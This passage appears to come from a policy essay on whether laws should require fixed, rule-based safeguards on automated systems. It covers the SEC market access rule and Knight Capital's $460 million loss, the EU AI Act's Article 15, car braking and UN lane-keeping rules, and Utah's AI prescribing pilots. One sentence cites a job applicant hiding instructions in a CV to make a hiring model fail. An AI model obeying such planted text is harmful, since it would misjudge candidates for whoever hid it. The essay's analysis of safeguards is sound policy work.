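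Nearly all the commenters supported the rule's aim, but several objected to the delay from sending orders through a broker's systems. They argued that it would make some trading strategies unprofitable, reduce trading and drive out small firms that relied on fast access. A 3-microsecond gate can matter to trading firms, which compete over microseconds, though it makes no difference to a refund conversation. The SEC accepted that the rule would slow orders, might reduce trading and could lead some small brokers to merge. It judged that the benefit of preventing unchecked access outweighed these drawbacks, and noted that the ban applied to every broker.

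One commenter suggested counting only completed trades towards a customer's limit. The SEC refused, because a customer can build up a huge exposure before the trades are counted. AWS's example of three $2,000 transfers that arrive together has the same problem. However, some trading strategies involve cancelling most orders, so counting every order in full would greatly overstate the risk. The SEC therefore let brokers discount open orders using a model of how many are likely to go through, as long as they keep checking the model's accuracy.

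Suppose a customer with a $1 million limit has $8 million of open orders. If the model predicts that 10% will go through, the broker counts $800,000 and accepts them all. If 30% then go through, the customer has $2.4 million of trades. The limit is still fixed, but the customer's trades can now exceed it.

The SEC estimated that compliance would cost an average broker about $83,000 to set up and $82,000 a year to maintain, or $113 million a year for all 1,375 brokers. Commenters' estimates ranged from $500,000 to more than $2 million a year for a single firm. The SEC replied that its figures were averages and that most brokers already had most of the controls. About 42% of its annual figure was for legal and compliance work, including $20,275 for five hours of the chief executive's time.

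### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, about a year after it became subject to the rule. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a software update. A technician copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges. The eighth still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched that function on.

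Knight had also moved the counter that the old function used to determine when an order was complete, so the eighth server kept trading long after it had filled the 212 customer orders it received. It made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. By the time Knight stopped it, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

Everything that failed was ordinary written code. A written limit protects against faults in such code just as it does against a model's mistakes.

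Knight had several checks on orders before they reached the faulty servers, but none that compared the orders going out with those coming in. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but trading didn't stop when the account exceeded it. At that morning's average rate, the trades would have passed $2 million in about a second. Staff monitored the firm's positions with a tool that raised no alarm and didn't display the limits. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but nobody acted on them.

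The SEC fined Knight $12 million, or 2.6% of what it had already lost, so the fine added little to Knight's reasons for being careful. The trades affected other investors by moving the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, but Knight bore much of the harm itself. This counts against the idea that firms neglect limits only because other people bear the losses. Knight seems to have neglected its own limits because nobody there had seriously considered this kind of failure.

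The rule already required what Knight lacked, an automatic capital limit connected to its order servers, which could have kept the loss to a small fraction of $460 million. But the rule relied on brokers to review themselves. According to the SEC, Knight's review had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without focusing on what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. The chief executive's certificate for 2012 didn't state that the controls complied with the rule.

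Knight's loss was about four times what the SEC estimated the rule would cost the whole industry to run each year. At that cost, the rule would pay for itself if it prevented one such loss every four years. If the commenters' higher estimates are closer to the truth, it would have to prevent many more. Nobody can count the losses the rule has prevented, because when a broker rejects an order, there is no loss to record.

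### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those that sort job applications or assess people for loans. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their lives, and as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Firms *may* achieve robustness through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. A firm can therefore use a Simplex design with a simple fallback, but it can also rely on a second trained model or on thorough testing of the first.

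Article 15 also requires measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model fail. This would cover instructions that a job applicant hides in a CV. A recruiter could respond with a written limit, such as a rule that the model's score alone can never reject or advance anyone, or by training the model to ignore hidden text. Article 15 allows either, but the technical standards that will support the Act could narrow the choice.

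None of these duties applies yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending regulation adopted in 2026 postponed the deadline for the main list of high-risk uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The deadline for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws is August 2028. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the expected year for the Act to take full effect. Cars mostly fall under separate vehicle-approval law. A refund agent is not on the high-risk list, so Article 15 would not protect its gate even after 2027.

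Compliance will still be expensive. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems to the European Commission. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of these systems and that the 2026 changes mainly bought time. A firm could spend all €40,400 on documents, data checks and testing without adding any fixed limits. The Act therefore imposes many of the costs that critics associate with mandates but gives little direct protection to written components.

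### Braking and automated driving

The US standard on automatic emergency braking, which NHTSA adopted in 2024, requires new cars to have a system that brakes by itself. In tests, the car must also avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph, and a pedestrian at up to about 40 mph, in daylight and darkness. Two further tests check for false braking, for example when the car drives over a steel plate in the road. These discourage manufacturers from passing the first tests by making the brakes oversensitive.

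The standard doesn't specify how the car should recognise a pedestrian or decide to brake. A manufacturer could use a trained model for both, even the same end-to-end model that drives the car, if it passed the tests. The standard therefore ensures that the car can brake in an emergency, but not that the braking system is independent. It also bars manufacturers from fitting a switch whose only purpose is to turn the system off, except in police vehicles. This ban addresses a different commercial pressure, from drivers who find the braking annoying.

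Such regulation might not have helped in Tempe. US law forbids manufacturers, dealers and repair shops from disabling required safety equipment, but the ban doesn't generally cover owners who modify their own vehicles. It is less clear whether the ban would cover a company like Uber, which fitted its own driving system to cars it owned.

No carmaker has to meet the standard yet because, as adopted, it applies to most new cars from September 2029. The main US carmakers' association argued that the 62 mph requirement was unrealistic and would make cars brake so early that others would run into them. In January 2025, it asked a court to overturn the standard. NHTSA could still change the speeds or the date before 2029.

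The international rules set more of the car's behaviour in numbers. UN Regulation No. 157, which many countries outside the US use to approve cars, covers systems that drive in a motorway lane without constant supervision. When another vehicle cuts in, the system must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than

*v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second and 6 is a braking rate in metres per second squared. If the car is doing 100 km/h and the other vehicle 70 km/h, the difference is 8.3 metres per second and the threshold is about 1.04 seconds. An engineer could put the formula straight into a validator, but a trained model that reliably avoids such collisions also complies.

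The regulation also requires a fallback that slows and stops the car if the driver ignores a request to take over. This resembles the Simplex pattern, except that the same software may control both the normal driving and the stop. UN negotiators planned a broader regulation on automated driving for 2026, based mainly on safety cases and audits of manufacturers. Under that approach, Waymo could cite its validation layer as evidence, while Wayve could try to make its safety case without one.

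### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah goes further than any of these by requiring written rules from companies that want an AI system to prescribe. The state can relax its licensing rules for one company at a time, usually for 12 months, in exchange for agreed safeguards. Bruce (2026) reported in October, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, that the state had approved a Nolla Health system that writes initial prescriptions for acne.

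Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of creams and gels. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* also lists "hard stops", which block or refer any patient who is under 18, pregnant, or has severe acne. Future proposals for new prescriptions must also have "deterministic, rules-based guardrails". This is the clearest requirement for non-learned components among the current AI rules discussed here.

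Some of the hard stops still depend on a model. Code can check a date of birth, but judging the severity of acne from the face photographs the system uses probably takes a trained model. If that model scores a severe case as mild, the written cut-off won't stop the prescription. The drug list is a stronger limit because the system can't prescribe isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that can cause serious birth defects, whatever the model's score.

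Human checks loosen as Utah's pilot goes on. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, with 500 patients, the system prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, doctors review a sample each week. According to the state's own description, however, two doctors must approve each early prescription, and the later samples can be monthly.

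Utah's design relaxes doctors' reviews as evidence builds up, and the cost of those reviews gives Nolla a reason to reach the later stages. Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month, so if each review cost $15, two would use up six months of a patient's fees. The drug list stays in place throughout, but it costs almost nothing per prescription, so Nolla has much less reason to ask for its removal.

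To advance, a system must agree with doctors in at least 95% of cases and miss no hard stops across hundreds of cases. Nolla claims more than 96% agreement so far. Only patients who should trigger a hard stop can reveal a miss, so the hard-stop test is less demanding than it sounds. If 30 of 300 patients should trigger a hard stop and all 30 do, the true miss rate could still be almost 10%. A serious failure returns the system to full human review, which limits the damage if the state has advanced it too soon.

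Utah has also changed its terms under criticism. Its first pilot, with the company Doctronic, covers only prescription renewals. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the system had to pass complex cases to a doctor. The board now has a working group that discusses proposals in advance. Doctors originally had to check 250 renewals in total before the system could act alone, but they must now check 250 in each group of drugs. The state has also removed two drugs from the approved list. It publishes such changes, so outsiders can see when a limit becomes stricter or looser.

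Utah's permission may not be enough. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review.

| Rule | What it requires | Does it demand a non-learned part? |
|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | Automatic rejection of orders above preset limits | In effect, yes, though a model may estimate exposure |
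| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Appropriate robustness and security | No, but it permits one |
| US braking standard | A braking function that passes set tests | No, but it permits one |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Numerical driving limits and a safe stop | No, but it permits one |
| Utah's first-prescription pilots | Drug lists, hard stops and staged review | Yes |

The UK's NCSC also recommends written safeguards for agents, but its advice isn't binding.

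### Objections to mandates

Critics argue that mandates lock in old technology. A law that capped automatic refunds at $200 would soon be out of date, as inflation reduced the value of the cap and better models made fewer mistakes. UN Regulation No. 157 at first limited automated lane-keeping to 60 km/h, and negotiators had to amend it in 2022 to allow 130 km/h. The market access rule mostly avoids this problem by stating what the check must do and leaving the figures to the broker. But this also lets a careless firm set a limit too high to be useful, so a regulator would need the power to reject unreasonable figures. Utah's agreements offer another solution, because they last 12 months and the state has to reconsider their terms before extending them.

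Knight's written limits, annual review and certificate were token compliance, and none of them stopped the trades. More detailed paperwork would probably not have helped, but a practical test might have. An examiner could have sent an order to each of Knight's servers in a test environment and checked that trading stopped once the server had filled it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* comes closer to this. It requires applicants to supply a demonstration version that the state can attack and, if the product uses generative AI, test cases from their own attacks. Such tests need skilled staff, and a state office can examine a handful of pilots much more thoroughly than a national regulator could examine thousands of agents.

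A mandate can also block a learned system that is safer on average. If a law had required human approval for every command a coding agent runs, Anthropic could not have made auto mode the default, even though its classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did. This is a good reason not to require a weak safeguard just because it is a fixed rule. The objection is weaker for rules such as a spending limit, which a firm can use alongside a learned guard. Utah's drug list, for example, doesn't prevent Nolla from improving its model.

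Even a good limit can become harmful, though. Suppose a mandatory check on a car's planned path prevents ten serious crashes per billion miles and causes three by braking for no reason. If a better driving model leaves only two crashes for the check to prevent, and the check still causes three, it causes more crashes than it prevents. The law should therefore let a firm apply for an exemption, using its record of overrides as evidence. The firm should have to justify the exemption, because it holds the data and gains from removing the check.

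The SEC conceded that its rule could hurt small brokers, which gives some support to the complaint that mandates favour incumbents. An annual cost of $82,000 is about 8% of revenue for a broker that earns $1 million, but less than 0.1% for one that earns $100 million. Smaller firms could reduce this cost by buying the controls from a supplier, as they can now buy a policy gate from AWS. A law could also exempt agents that can't do much damage, whatever the size of the firm.

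The advantage Axios saw for Waymo in self-driving cars depends on which standards regulators adopt. If regulators demanded evidence from hundreds of millions of miles of driving, or required lidar and detailed maps, a newcomer could hardly compete. A rule that required only an independent check on the car's final path would cost much less to meet, and an inspector could test the check before the newcomer had driven those miles.
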